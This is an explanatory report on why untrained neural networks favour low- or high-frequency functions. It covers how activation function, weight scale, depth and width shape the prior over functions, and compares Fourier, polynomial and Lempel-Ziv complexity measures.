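# Why untrained neural networks favour low or high frequencies: activation function, weight scale and depth

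## Random weights as a probability distribution over functions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights and biases. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Before training starts, the software sets them to random numbers, so an untrained network already computes some function. How that function behaves depends on the network's internal components. With some components it almost always changes slowly as the input changes, while with others it can rise and fall many times over the same range. Researchers study this difference because it may help explain why trained networks predict well outside their training data.

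### The network and its activation functions

The multilayer perceptron, or fully connected network, is the plainest kind. It takes a list of d numbers, x, and passes it through a series of hidden layers, each of which replaces x by

φ(Wx + b).

Here W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of biases, and φ is the activation function, a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. Each neuron produces one entry of the result by adding a bias to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applying φ. The width of a layer is its number of neurons. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2021) defines depth as the number of hidden layers. The final layer, which produces the output, has weights and a bias but no activation function. Without φ, a network of any depth would compute a linear function.

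Five activation functions matter most here.

| Activation | φ(z) | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | Zero for negative z, then a straight line of slope 1, with a kink where they meet |
| GELU | z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z | Close to ReLU from a distance, but smooth, with a shallow dip below zero to the left of the origin |
| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | An S-curve from −1 to 1, nearly flat at both ends |
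| Sine | sin z | An endless wave between −1 and 1 |
| Gaussian | exp(−z²/2), up to a choice of width | A single bump at zero that dies away on both sides |

GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) is not closely related to the Gaussian bump, despite its name. In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) derived it as the average output, z·Φ(z), of a random switch that passes z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise gives zero. They describe it as a smoothed ReLU, and the two functions agree far from zero. Doubling z always doubles ReLU's output, but *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) points out that multiplying every input to GELU by the same factor never merely rescales the output, unless the factor is 1.

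### From a draw of weights to a function

Take a network with one input, two ReLU neurons and one output, and leave out the output bias:

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + a₂ ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

Suppose a random draw gives f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(−x). As x goes from −1 to 1, the output falls from 1 to 0.5, stays flat until x = 0, and climbs to 1.5. A second draw from the same architecture might give a different function, f(x) = ReLU(0.4x + 0.4) − ReLU(1.2x − 0.6), which climbs from 0 to a peak of 0.6 at x = 0.5 and then drops to 0.2. One could draw a million such functions and count how many have some property of interest.

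The count depends on how one draws. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, take each bias uniformly from −1 to 1 and each weight uniformly from −s to s, with

s = α √(6 / (n_in + n_out)),

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of values that enter and leave the layer. Setting α = 1 gives a common recipe for starting values, due to Glorot and Bengio; a larger α gives larger weights. Both draws above lie within the ranges for α = 1, where s is about 1.41. Teney and colleagues also tried Gaussian and long-tailed distributions, among others, with similar findings.

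*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines a map from each setting of a network's weights and biases to the function the network then computes. The probability of a function is the total probability of all the settings that produce it. An architecture and a weight distribution together therefore define a prior over functions, which in Bayesian statistics means a probability distribution held before seeing any data. If outputs can vary continuously, any single function usually has probability zero, so it makes more sense to ask about a property of the function, such as how often its curve changes direction.

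An even spread of weights need not produce an even spread of functions. Many settings of the weights give the same function (swapping two neurons of a layer along with their connections changes nothing, for example), so some functions take up a large part of weight space and others very little. Teney and colleagues compare this with choosing points in a disc by polar coordinates. Sampling the radius and angle uniformly concentrates the points near the centre, although it can reach every part of the disc. Similarly, a sufficiently large ReLU network can approximate practically any continuous function, but a complicated one needs finely adjusted weights that random sampling rarely produces. An untrained network's "preference" or "bias" means only this unevenness.

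Hanin gives two reasons to study untrained networks. Training nearly always starts from random weights, so their statistics describe the starting point. And in certain very large networks, no single weight has to move far to fit the data, so the statistics at the start largely determine what happens afterwards. He attaches several caveats about network size and initialisation to the second reason.

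### What frequency means

Fourier analysis represents a function as a sum of sine waves. A function has high frequency when short waves make up much of that sum, so its output rises and falls quickly as the input changes. If sine replaces ReLU in the first draw above, f becomes sin(x + 0.5) + sin(−x), which equals about 0.49 cos(x + 0.25) and forms one shallow arch between −1 and 1. Multiplying the hidden weights and biases by ten turns this function into about 1.20 cos(10x + 2.5), which has just over three full waves in the same interval. The same change to the ReLU version makes its valley ten times as tall but keeps the shape.

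*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of frequency for images. Image frequency measures how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next, while response frequency measures how fast the network's output changes as the pixel values change. A photograph of gravel has many high image frequencies, but a classifier that gives the same label to every slightly altered copy of it has a low response frequency near that photograph. If a tiny change to a few pixels flips the label, the response frequency is high. The paper cites adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier, as a case of this. In this report, "frequency" means response frequency throughout.

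The two notions of frequency coincide in a common experiment where a network represents a single picture by mapping each position to its brightness. They can also interact. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil (2021) found that the frequency behaviour of trained image classifiers is sensitive to the low image frequencies that dominate natural pictures.

### Spectral bias of training and two neighbouring claims

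Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. It tends to fit low frequencies first. Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, called this the Frequency Principle; Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, called it spectral bias. Rahaman and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 neurons to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies 5, 10, and so on up to 50, from 200 evenly spaced points. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest, so that the high frequencies accounted for most of the initial error.

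The pattern extends beyond toy curves. Xu and colleagues measured it on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using tanh and ReLU networks and VGG16, a much larger image classifier. It also occurs with algorithms other than plain gradient descent. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) includes quasi-Newton methods, which also use estimates of curvature, among them. These results concern the order in which training removes errors and don't show what function the network computes before training.

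Learning low frequencies first does not mean that a trained network ends up simple, because it can still learn high frequencies later. When Rahaman and colleagues added high-frequency noise to MNIST training targets, the error on clean held-out targets reached its minimum early, then rose as the network fit the noise. Whether the final function is simple therefore depends on the data, when training stops, and where in the input space the function is measured. On CIFAR-10, Fridovich-Keil found that changes which improve test accuracy tend to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class.

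The claim that untrained networks are already simple involves only an architecture and a distribution of weights, with no data, error to reduce or training algorithm. It can fail where the claim that training fits low frequencies first holds. Xu and colleagues saw low frequencies come first in tanh networks, yet an untrained tanh network gives slowly varying functions only while its weights are small enough. The two biases may even depend on the activation function in opposite ways. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes the kinks of ReLU as weakening the spectral bias of training, whereas ReLU is the activation whose untrained networks are most reliably low in frequency. This is a short remark in a paper on another subject and does not settle how activation functions rank, but it is reason enough not to infer one claim from the other.

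In another experiment, Rahaman and colleagues perturbed the weights of a trained network in random directions. The high-frequency parts of the function deteriorated much faster than the low-frequency parts. They inferred that the weights which express high frequencies occupy a small volume of weight space. A function that occupies a small volume is also improbable when the weights are drawn at random. Their experiment used ReLU, so the inference does not carry over to sine or tanh without further evidence.

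### The limit of very wide networks

The prior over functions has an exact description when the layers are very wide. With one hidden layer of m neurons, and output weights whose variance shrinks as 1/m, the output is a sum of m independent random terms. By the central limit theorem it approaches a normal distribution as m grows, and the outputs at several inputs approach a joint normal distribution. A random function with this property at every finite set of inputs is a Gaussian process. Radford Neal established the result for one hidden layer in the 1990s; Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, and Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to deep networks. If the average output is zero, the covariance kernel K(x, y), which gives the covariance of the outputs at inputs x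 and y, determines the whole distribution. With normally distributed weights and biases one can compute it layer by layer:

K₁(x, y) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·y)/d

Kₗ₊₁(x, y) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)]

Here σ_b² is the variance of the biases, and σ_w² is the variance of the weights multiplied by the number of values that enter the layer. E denotes an average over two jointly normal variables u and v with mean zero, variances Kₗ(x, x) and Kₗ(y, y), and covariance Kₗ(x, y). The activation function affects the kernel only through this average. ReLU gives the arccosine kernel listed in *On Connecting Deep Trigonometric Networks with Deep Gaussian Processes* (2022), and S-shaped activations give an arcsine kernel. The kernel also determines how fast typical functions vary, which is slowly if the outputs at x and y remain strongly correlated as y moves away from x, and fast if the correlation drops at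 once.

Real networks have finite width, so the Gaussian description is approximate. For a fixed set of inputs and one hidden layer of width m, *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) gives an upper bound on the error that shrinks as 1/√m and covers ReLU, GELU and tanh. For polynomial activations, the paper proves the same rate for the whole function at once, over any bounded, closed set of inputs. The weight distribution also matters. *Random ReLU Neural Networks as Non-Gaussian Processes* (2024) constructs random ReLU networks that stay non-Gaussian even in a wide limit.

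### Where the question came from

Neural networks often have far more weights than training examples and can memorise randomly assigned labels, yet they generalise well when the labels are real. Valle Pérez and colleagues proposed that this happens mainly because the prior over functions gives simple functions far more probability than complex ones. Many researchers credited the training algorithm instead, but Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that networks generalise under quite different algorithms. Their evidence from random sampling came from ReLU networks.

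*A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) uses the wide-network kernel to argue that the bias towards simple functions is not universal, because large weights and many layers can make it arbitrarily weak in networks with S-shaped activations. Teney and colleagues then compared activation functions one by one in networks of ordinary size. They found that ReLU networks always favoured low frequencies and GELU networks nearly always did, while the result for tanh, sine and Gaussian activations depended strongly on weight scale and depth. They named the preference for low frequencies the Neural Redshift, after the physical effects that lower a signal's frequency.

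Their formal version also covers trained networks. They propose that each architecture, with a given weight distribution, has a preferred complexity that nearly all its random networks share, and that the complexity of the trained network rises or falls with it. They also propose that, of two architectures, the one whose trained complexity is closer to the target function's generalises better. They don't specify the monotonic function relating untrained to trained complexity, so the proposal predicts the direction of a change but usually not its size.

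## Three measures of how complex a function is

Teney and colleagues compare activation functions by scoring the functions that random networks compute. They use networks with two inputs and one output. They run each network on a 64 by 64 grid of evenly spaced points over the square [−1, 1]² and use the 4,096 outputs to compute scores for average frequency, average polynomial degree and compressibility. The scores usually rise and fall together on random networks, but they rank some very simple functions in opposite orders.

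### Fourier complexity

The discrete Fourier transform writes the table of outputs as a sum of waves. Each wave has a pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), which count its cycles across the square in the two directions. Its coefficient is

f̃(k) = Σ f(x) e^(−2πi k·x/64),

where the sum runs over the grid points and x here means a point's row and column number, from 0 to 63. The magnitude |f̃(k)| is the strength of the wave. The coefficient also records where the peaks lie, but the score ignores this. Since 64 points cannot capture more than 32 cycles, k₁ and k₂ run from 0 to 32. Fourier complexity is the average frequency, weighted by magnitude:

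C_Fourier(f) = Σ |f̃(k)| ‖k‖ / Σ |f̃(k)|, with ‖k‖ = √(k₁² + k₂²).

A wave with 3 cycles in one direction and 4 in the other therefore has frequency 5.

One can work out the score by hand on a single line of 64 points. One full sine period, sin(2πn/64) for n = 0 to 63, has a single nonzero coefficient, at k = 1, so it scores 1. A straight line from −1 to 1 scores about 8.7, because the transform treats the 64 points as one period of a repeating pattern, which turns the line into a sawtooth with a sudden drop between periods. The sawtooth's coefficients are proportional to 1/sin(πk/64), which shrinks slowly as k grows, and the weighted average is 766/87.8. A sine wave with eight full periods scores 8, so the straight line is slightly more complex by this measure.

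The line's score also depends on the grid. With 128 points it rises to 15.0, while the sine still scores 1. Weighting by squared magnitude would lower the 64-point score to 2.8, because the many weak high frequencies would count for less. Teney and colleagues use the same grid and weighting for every network, so their comparisons are fair in that respect. But some of each score comes from a mismatch between opposite edges of the square, not from oscillation inside it.

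The formula as printed also covers only half of the possible wave directions. A wave running along one diagonal has two positive frequency numbers, but its mirror image has one positive and one negative, so both sums omit it. Random networks favour neither diagonal, so this should matter little for averages over many networks.

### Offsets and scale

The paper's main text starts the sums at k = 1, while its appendix includes the zero frequency, whose coefficient is the sum of all the outputs. This coefficient adds nothing to the numerator, where its weight is 0, but it can make the denominator much larger.

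The function 1 + 0.01 cos(2π·20n/64) is a constant with a faint ripple. The constant's coefficient has magnitude 64 and the ripple's has magnitude 0.32. The function scores 20 if the zero frequency is excluded, and 0.32 × 20 / 64.32, or about 0.1, if it is included, as in the appendix formula. A constant function scores 0 under the appendix formula and has no score under the other, which gives 0/0. Moving the straight line up so that it runs from 0 to 2 lowers its appendix score from 8.7 to 5.1.

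Both versions are defensible. Excluding the zero frequency measures how fast the output varies, regardless of how small the variations are, while including it makes the score also depend on their size relative to the average output. The choice matters most when the weight scale changes. Teney and colleagues scale the weights but not the biases, so a network with tiny weights is close to a constant. If the zero frequency is included, the network's score can rise as the weights grow just because the variations become larger relative to the constant, even if their shape stays the same.

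Multiplying the whole output by a constant changes neither version of the Fourier score, because the factor cancels. The compression measure described below also adjusts to each function's own range, and the paper's greyscale pictures stretch the lowest output to black and the highest to white, so the 1% ripple looks as bold as a full-strength wave. These scores and pictures therefore don't show how steep a function is. If larger weights make a ReLU network's whole output ten times as large, a small step in the input moves the output ten times as far, but the Fourier score stays the same. A claim that ReLU networks stay "simple" at any weight scale is about the shape of the function and doesn't mean that the output stays insensitive to the input.

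Teney and colleagues also rescale each measure's final scores so that the observed values run from 0 to 1. A plotted score of 0.5 is therefore halfway between the lowest and highest values they observed, and does not represent a number of cycles.

### Polynomial complexity

One can also build a function out of polynomials:

f(x) ≈ c₀P₀(x) + c₁P₁(x) + … + c_N P_N(x), with N = 100.

Here P₀ is a constant, P₁ is a straight line, and each Pₙ has degree n. The polynomials are orthogonal, meaning the integral of the product of any two different ones, with a suitable weighting, is zero, so each coefficient can be computed separately. Polynomial complexity is the average degree weighted by the size of the coefficients, Σ|cₙ|n / Σ|cₙ|. It includes the constant term, so an offset lowers it, just as the zero frequency does.

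Teney and colleagues tried Legendre, Chebyshev and Hermite polynomials and found the Chebyshev ones the most numerically stable. The formula they print for the coefficients,

cₙ = ½(2n + 1) ∫ f(x) Pₙ(x) dx, from −1 to 1,

is the Legendre one. Chebyshev polynomials need the extra weight 1/√(1 − x²) inside the integral and a different constant in front. Hermite polynomials are orthogonal over the whole real line, with a bell-shaped weight. With two inputs, each term is a product of a polynomial in one input and a polynomial in the other, and its degree counts as √(n₁² + n₂²). The function xy, which has degree 2 in the ordinary sense, thus scores about 1.4.

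The integrals are estimated with the trapezoidal rule on the same 64 by 64 grid, excluding the three points nearest each edge, where the calculation is least stable. This leaves 58 points in each direction to estimate 101 coefficients, so the coefficients at the highest degrees cannot all be independent.

With polynomials, a straight line through the origin has one nonzero coefficient and scores exactly 1, with no penalty for ends that don't meet. The full sine period needs several odd-degree polynomials and scores 2.3 with Chebyshev polynomials or 2.4 with Legendre ones. The line is therefore simpler than the sine by the polynomial measure but more complex by the Fourier measure, because a function scores low when it resembles the early members of the family used to build it.

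### LZ complexity and Kolmogorov complexity

More generally, an object can be called simple if it has a short description. Kolmogorov complexity makes this idea precise. *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (2026) defines it as the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the object. No algorithm can compute this length for every object, so researchers estimate it with compression programs. If a compressor shortens a string, the short version and the decompressor together form a program that produces the string.

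Lempel-Ziv compression, the basis of the Zip format, cuts a string into phrases and exploits repetition. There are two common rules, which Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Typical Strings*, describe in detail. LZ76, from 1976, finds the longest match between the upcoming text and anything earlier, then adds one new symbol to complete the phrase. LZ78, from 1978, takes the shortest upcoming phrase that is not yet in its dictionary. Compare two strings of ten symbols:

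- LZ76 cuts 0101010101 into 0, 1, 01010101: three phrases, since a match may overlap the text it is copying.
- LZ76 cuts 0110100010 into 0, 1, 10, 100, 010: five phrases.

LZ78 splits both strings into five dictionary entries and one leftover symbol. Each new entry extends a known phrase by only one symbol, so the repetition in the first string takes longer to reduce the number of entries.

A network's outputs are real numbers that rarely repeat exactly, so Teney and colleagues round them to 10 evenly spaced levels within the function's range. They then read the grid of rounded values column by column as one sequence and count the entries in the dictionary that Lempel-Ziv compression builds. Using more levels made virtually no difference as long as there were enough points, and reading the grid in a snake, zigzag or spiral order made very little difference.

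Other studies adjust the raw count. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) applies the LZ76 rule to a string of length n forwards and backwards, averages the two phrase counts and multiplies the average by log₂ n. The raw rule counts two phrases in any constant string longer than one symbol. The paper gives constant strings a separate value, log₂ n, because a program that prints n zeros needs to store little more than the number n.

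LZ complexity can greatly overestimate Kolmogorov complexity because it detects repeated stretches of symbols, and a function can have a short description without them. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but they look random, and *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) notes that standard compressors cannot handle such output effectively. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates description length by prequential coding, which encodes each example in turn with a model that has learned from the earlier ones.

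### Lines, steps, spikes and mixtures

The table shows all the measures for four functions on a 64-point line. The polynomial column uses exact integrals up to degree 100, and the last column counts LZ76 phrases after sorting the outputs into ten equal bands.

| Function | Fourier, zero omitted | Fourier, zero included | Chebyshev degree | LZ76 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sine period | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 19 |
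| Line from −1 to 1 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 1 | 11 |
| Step from −1 to 1, halfway along | 7.5 | 7.5 | 17 | 3 |
| Single spike of height 1, zero elsewhere | 16.5 | 16 | about 50 | 3 |

Each of the first three functions is the simplest of the four by some measure. The sine has the lowest frequency, the line has the lowest degree, and the step ties with the spike for the best compression. The step also has a lower Fourier score than the line. Both have sudden jumps once the pattern repeats, but the step has no even frequencies apart from zero, which lowers its average slightly. The polynomial family can also matter a great deal. The step scores 17 with Chebyshev polynomials and 35 with Legendre polynomials.

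The spike contains every frequency at equal strength, so its Fourier score is the average of the available frequencies. White noise, in which every output is an independent random number, also has a flat spectrum on average, so it scores about the same. The spike compresses much better, because it is almost all zeros while the noise has little repetition. A sequence that alternates between −1 and 1 has the highest possible Fourier score, 32, but LZ76 splits it into only three phrases.

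An average also doesn't measure how spread out the frequencies are. Two equally strong waves with frequencies 2 and 30 have a Fourier complexity of 16, the same as a single wave with frequency 16. Teney and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they found that the magnitudes in their random networks' spectra always formed a single hump, which makes an average a reasonable summary for those networks. A trained network that combines a smooth trend with fine detail might have two humps. Even when there is only one hump, the average doesn't show how quickly the magnitudes fall at high frequencies.

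### Why the measures agree on random networks

Despite these disagreements, Teney and colleagues found that Fourier, polynomial and LZ complexity were closely correlated across random networks. Maps of the average score by depth and weight scale looked nearly identical for the Fourier and LZ measures.

A likely reason is that a slowly varying function, which has strong low frequencies, changes little from one grid point to the next. After rounding, it produces long runs of the same symbol, which compress well. Montoya, Cifre and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function*, studied this link in signals that vary over time. They generated random strings of 0s and 1s with different lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation ρ between each symbol and the next. The string switches symbol with probability (1 − ρ)/2, so raising ρ from 0.6 to 0.95 reduces the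 switches from one in every 5 steps to one in every 40. LZ complexity fell steadily as ρ rose. This is expected in theory, because the normalised LZ complexity of a very long string approaches the entropy rate, the average amount of new information per symbol, which drops from 0.72 to 0.17 bits over that range. They found the same inverse relation in recordings of human brain activity.

This explains why the measures agree on irregular functions that differ mainly in how fast they vary. The explanation does not hold for regular functions such as the alternating sequence, which is easy to compress even though its neighbouring outputs differ as much as possible. Random networks seldom produce such functions, so a high correlation between the measures on random networks gives little information about how they would compare on other functions.

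Erturk and colleagues show that two compression measures, LZ76 and LZ78, can appear equally sensitive on one sample of strings but differ widely on another. They flipped one symbol in binary strings of length 200 and recorded the change in complexity. When they drew the strings uniformly at random, which almost always gives highly complex ones, the average change was 3.0 for both measures. When they sampled every complexity level equally often, the average change was 7.8 for LZ76 and 36 for LZ78, and the difference was greatest for simple strings. Random ReLU networks produce mostly simple functions, so the choice of compression measure could matter more for them than tests on random strings suggest.

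Teney and colleagues also point out that none of their measures captures the distinctive patterns that activation functions leave in the pictures, though these patterns are obvious to the eye. Two networks can have the same average frequency and still favour quite different functions.

### Functions with many inputs

A full grid is impractical beyond a few inputs. With ten inputs, 64 values per input would give more than a billion billion points, and an MNIST image has 784 inputs. The usual solution is to measure the output along paths through the input space. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) did this early on, using straight lines and circular arcs between two inputs.

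For their image experiments, Teney and colleagues choose m random corners of the input cube and take m evenly spaced points between each corner and the next. They apply the LZ measure to the outputs and also to the differences between successive outputs (for example, 2, 3, 3 for the outputs 10, 12, 15, 18). Including the differences made the estimates more stable. They did not use two other approximations by Xu and colleagues, a projection method for individual frequencies and a filtering method that separates frequencies only coarsely.

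Fridovich-Keil measures how a classifier's outputs change along lines between pairs of real images, typically with 50 to 100 blended images on each line. She takes the Fourier transform of the outputs along each line and reports the share of the total magnitude above 0.05 cycles per step. When she tested the method on a known function, the correct label plus a wave, this share rose with the wave's frequency. As a real classifier trained, the share fell on lines between images of the same class and rose on lines between images of different classes, so averaging over all lines could hide both trends.

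Frequencies along a line also cannot be compared directly with those on a full grid. A wave has a lower frequency along a line at an angle to the direction in which it varies, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions a random line is nearly at right angles to that direction for any given wave. With 784 inputs, the frequency per unit of distance along a random line is typically around 3% of the wave's true frequency.

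Total variation adds up all the rises and falls of the output along a path, |f(x₂) − f(x₁)| + |f(x₃) − f(x₂)| + …, and averages the totals over many paths. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, use 200 paths of 100 points each between training examples with different labels. They first subtract the straight line that joins the outputs at the two ends, so a linear function scores 0, whereas its Fourier score is 8.7. Total variation is easier to implement than a Fourier transform, and it correlated closely with a Fourier-based score in a large set of tanh networks trained on one table of electricity data. Its values can't be compared between datasets because the distances between examples differ.

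Unlike Fourier complexity, total variation depends on the size of the output. A sine wave with k periods and amplitude A has a total variation of 4kA, so one period of amplitude 10 has the same total variation as ten periods of amplitude 1. Networks trained on the same labels have outputs of roughly similar size, which may be why the two measures agreed so well in that test. In untrained ReLU networks, larger weights would raise the total variation without changing the frequency, so total variation cannot replace the Fourier measure unless one first rescales the outputs.

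In 2026 Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, proposed a polynomial measure for large networks called effective degree. It fits a Chebyshev polynomial to the network's output along a line between two data points and computes

ED = Σ |cₖ| k,

then averages over many lines. A normalised version divides by Σ|cₖ|, which gives the same weighted mean degree as before, now along a line. The raw version grows with the size of the output, as total variation does, but ignores a constant offset. The normalised version ignores size but falls when the offset is large.

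Ordinary degree would be a poor measure here, because a negligible term can determine it. Adding a millionth of the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 50 to a straight line raises the degree from 1 to 50, but raises the effective degree only to 1.00005. Zhang and colleagues also checked that measuring along lines preserves the ranking of polynomials. The function xy has degree 2 but is linear along any horizontal or vertical line. They proved that such exceptional directions have probability zero when the endpoints come from a continuous distribution, so with enough random lines the polynomial of higher degree also has the higher average degree. The proof covers only ordinary degree and exact polynomials, so it does not show how well effective degree ranks neural networks.

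Sampling more points near the ends of each line makes the Chebyshev polynomial fit much more stable at high degrees than even spacing does. If a network has many outputs, these can first be compressed to a few main components. Legendre polynomials performed similarly to Chebyshev polynomials when the measure was used as a penalty during training. Replacing the real images at the ends of the lines with random noise slightly weakened the correlation between effective degree and the gap between training and test accuracy. This dependence on data is useful for studying trained networks. For an untrained network, it adds a choice that is not part of the prior over functions, because the same random function can look simple along lines between photographs and complex elsewhere.

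## What random networks with different activation functions compute

The main experiment in *Neural Redshift* varies depth and weight size together, using one to six hidden layers and ten values of the weight-scale factor α, starting from 1. Every bias still comes from the range −1 to 1. For each combination of depth and α, Teney and colleagues average the complexity of the functions that random networks compute. They plot these averages in one heatmap per activation function.

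This section adds two activation functions, Swish and SELU. Swish is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and looks much like GELU. SELU is a straight line with slope slightly above 1 for positive z and 1.76(eᶻ − 1) for negative z, so it levels off at about −1.76 as z becomes more negative.

| Activation | Largest α | Average frequency as weights and depth grow |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10 | Stays low |
| GELU, Swish, SELU | 10 | Stays low, with a slight rise |
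| Sine | 20 | Rises steeply |
| Gaussian | 30 | Rises steeply |
| tanh | 50 | Rises steeply |

The ranges of α differ between heatmaps, so cells in the same position do not represent the same weight scale. The last row is α = 10 for GELU but α = 50 for tanh, which explains part of the visible contrast between their maps. The different ranges don't explain all of it, though. In separate pictures, Teney and colleagues compare ReLU and tanh networks with three hidden layers at α = 1 and α = 6, and only the tanh functions become more complex as α increases.

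### ReLU and its smooth relatives

Random ReLU networks gave low scores at every depth and weight scale, and Teney and colleagues describe the variation between draws as essentially zero. The variation is small relative to a wide scale, which runs from 0 to 1 over all the functions they observed, including ones that look like pure noise. Two ReLU functions that look noticeably different can therefore still have similar low scores.

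GELU, Swish and SELU are nearly as reliable as ReLU, but their complexity rises slightly with depth and weight scale. The increase is hard to see on the heatmaps, so it is also plotted as lines. The authors attribute it to rescaling, which changes the shape of these functions but not that of ReLU.

The paper claims that other weight distributions give similar results, including Gaussian weights, long-tailed weights (mostly small with a few very large ones) and weights drawn evenly from the inside of a ball. It refers to an appendix for these comparisons, but neither the appendix posted with the paper nor the official supplement contains them. The published heatmaps therefore support the results only for uniform weights.

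### No fixed preference for high frequencies

Sine, Gaussian and tanh networks have no preferred frequency that holds at every weight scale. They produce slowly varying functions when the weights are small and the network is shallow, and rapidly varying ones as the weights or depth increase.

If a sine neuron's weight for one input is w, its output completes w/π waves as that input goes from −1 to 1. With two inputs and 256 neurons in the first layer, α = 1 limits w to about 0.15, which gives at most a twentieth of a wave, so a network with one such hidden layer computes something close to a flat or gently tilted surface. At α = 20, the neurons with the largest weights complete about one wave along each input. At this width, a network needs several layers to produce much higher frequencies.

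With tanh, default software settings can be enough to hide the high frequencies completely. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) measures a random tanh network under the default settings of PyTorch, a programming library. PyTorch draws hidden weights from a range about 0.58 times as wide as Glorot and Bengio's when neighbouring layers have equal width. With inputs between −1 and 1, the typical value entering tanh was 0.29 in the first layer, then 0.16, 0.09 and 0.055 in the next three. Tanh differs from a straight line by less than 3% at 0.29 and by about 0.1% at 0.055, so the whole network was nearly linear. By the polynomial measure, it would be about as simple as a non-constant function can be, and simpler than a ReLU function with a visible kink.

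The heatmaps leave out this region because they start at α = 1. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that most of their weights are larger than the usual starting weights for training. They argue that the results still matter because training can produce large values inside a network, which have the same effect.

### Width

Teney and colleagues list width among the properties that don't affect complexity. More neurons let a network represent more functions after training, but they don't change which kind of function random weights tend to produce. They attribute this to the contributions of a layer's neurons averaging out.

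For one hidden layer, this can be made exact. Suppose m neurons have independent output weights with mean zero. When one squares the strength of some frequency in the output and averages over random draws, the products between different neurons cancel, which leaves

E|f̃(k)|² = m · Var(a) · E|φ̃(k)|²,

where Var(a) is the variance of the output weights and φ̃(k) is the coefficient of a single neuron's output at frequency k. Doubling m strengthens every nonzero frequency by the same factor, so the balance between high and low frequencies stays the same. What does change is the variation between draws. A network with one sine neuron produces a single wave, which may be slow or fast, while a thousand neurons produce nearly the full mixture every time.

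The argument assumes that widening the layer leaves the weights into each neuron unchanged. Width by itself has no effect, but under the Glorot and Bengio formula, widening the first layer also shrinks its weights, because their range depends on the number of neurons as well as the number of inputs. With two inputs, going from 64 to 1,024 neurons shrinks the range from 0.30α to 0.076α, which makes the waves in a sine network with one hidden layer about four times as long. None of the paper's plots vary the width, so it is unclear how much of this effect its scores would detect.

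### What the pictures add

With one hidden layer, the distinctive patterns in the greyscale pictures come from the individual neurons. Each neuron's output varies in only one direction across the square. A ReLU neuron gives a flat area and a steady ramp that meet along a straight crease. A tanh neuron with large weights gives two plateaus separated by a steep edge. A Gaussian neuron gives a narrow ridge on a flat background, and a sine neuron gives stripes across the whole picture.

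Adding many tanh edges makes a patchwork of nearly level regions, while adding many sine stripes makes an interference pattern with hardly any level regions. The two can have the same average frequency, but only the patchwork resembles a task where the right answer is constant over large areas and changes abruptly between them. These differences in shape probably matter in practice, because in training experiments by Teney and colleagues, some activation functions failed on a difficult task even after their frequency preference was tuned. In their 2025 follow-up, Teney and colleagues still listed describing network preferences "beyond complexity" as an open problem.

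### A network made of Fourier coefficients

To show that neural networks need not favour simple functions, Teney and colleagues built a network that treats all frequencies alike. It has one hidden layer with sine activations:

f(x) = Σ aₖ sin(π k·x + pₖ).

The sum runs over pairs of whole numbers k, which count cycles across the square as before. These fixed pairs replace the usual random input weights. Only the strengths aₖ and the phases pₖ, which shift each wave, are random and trainable.

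Every strength comes from the same distribution, so fast waves are typically as strong as slow ones. But far more pairs k have large values than small ones, so fast waves dominate the sum, and the average frequency is about 25 cycles. Because the phases are random, the waves reinforce each other at random places, and the picture looks like white noise. Making all the strengths larger only multiplies the output by a constant, so the score is high at any weight scale.

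An ordinary sine network uses the same activation function, but its input weights cluster around zero, so low frequencies dominate until α is large. The activation function alone therefore does not determine the preferred frequency. The paper calls the Fourier version "unbiased". This is true of individual frequencies but misleading about complexity, because practically all its random functions are highly complex.

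They trained this network on 40% of the pixels of a 64 by 64 photograph, about 1,640 points, and used it to predict the rest. It reproduced the training pixels perfectly, but its other predictions looked essentially random. The prior over functions helps to explain why. In white noise, the values at two different grid points are almost uncorrelated, so a known pixel carries almost no information about its neighbour. A prior that favours slow variation makes neighbouring values similar, as they are in most of a photograph.

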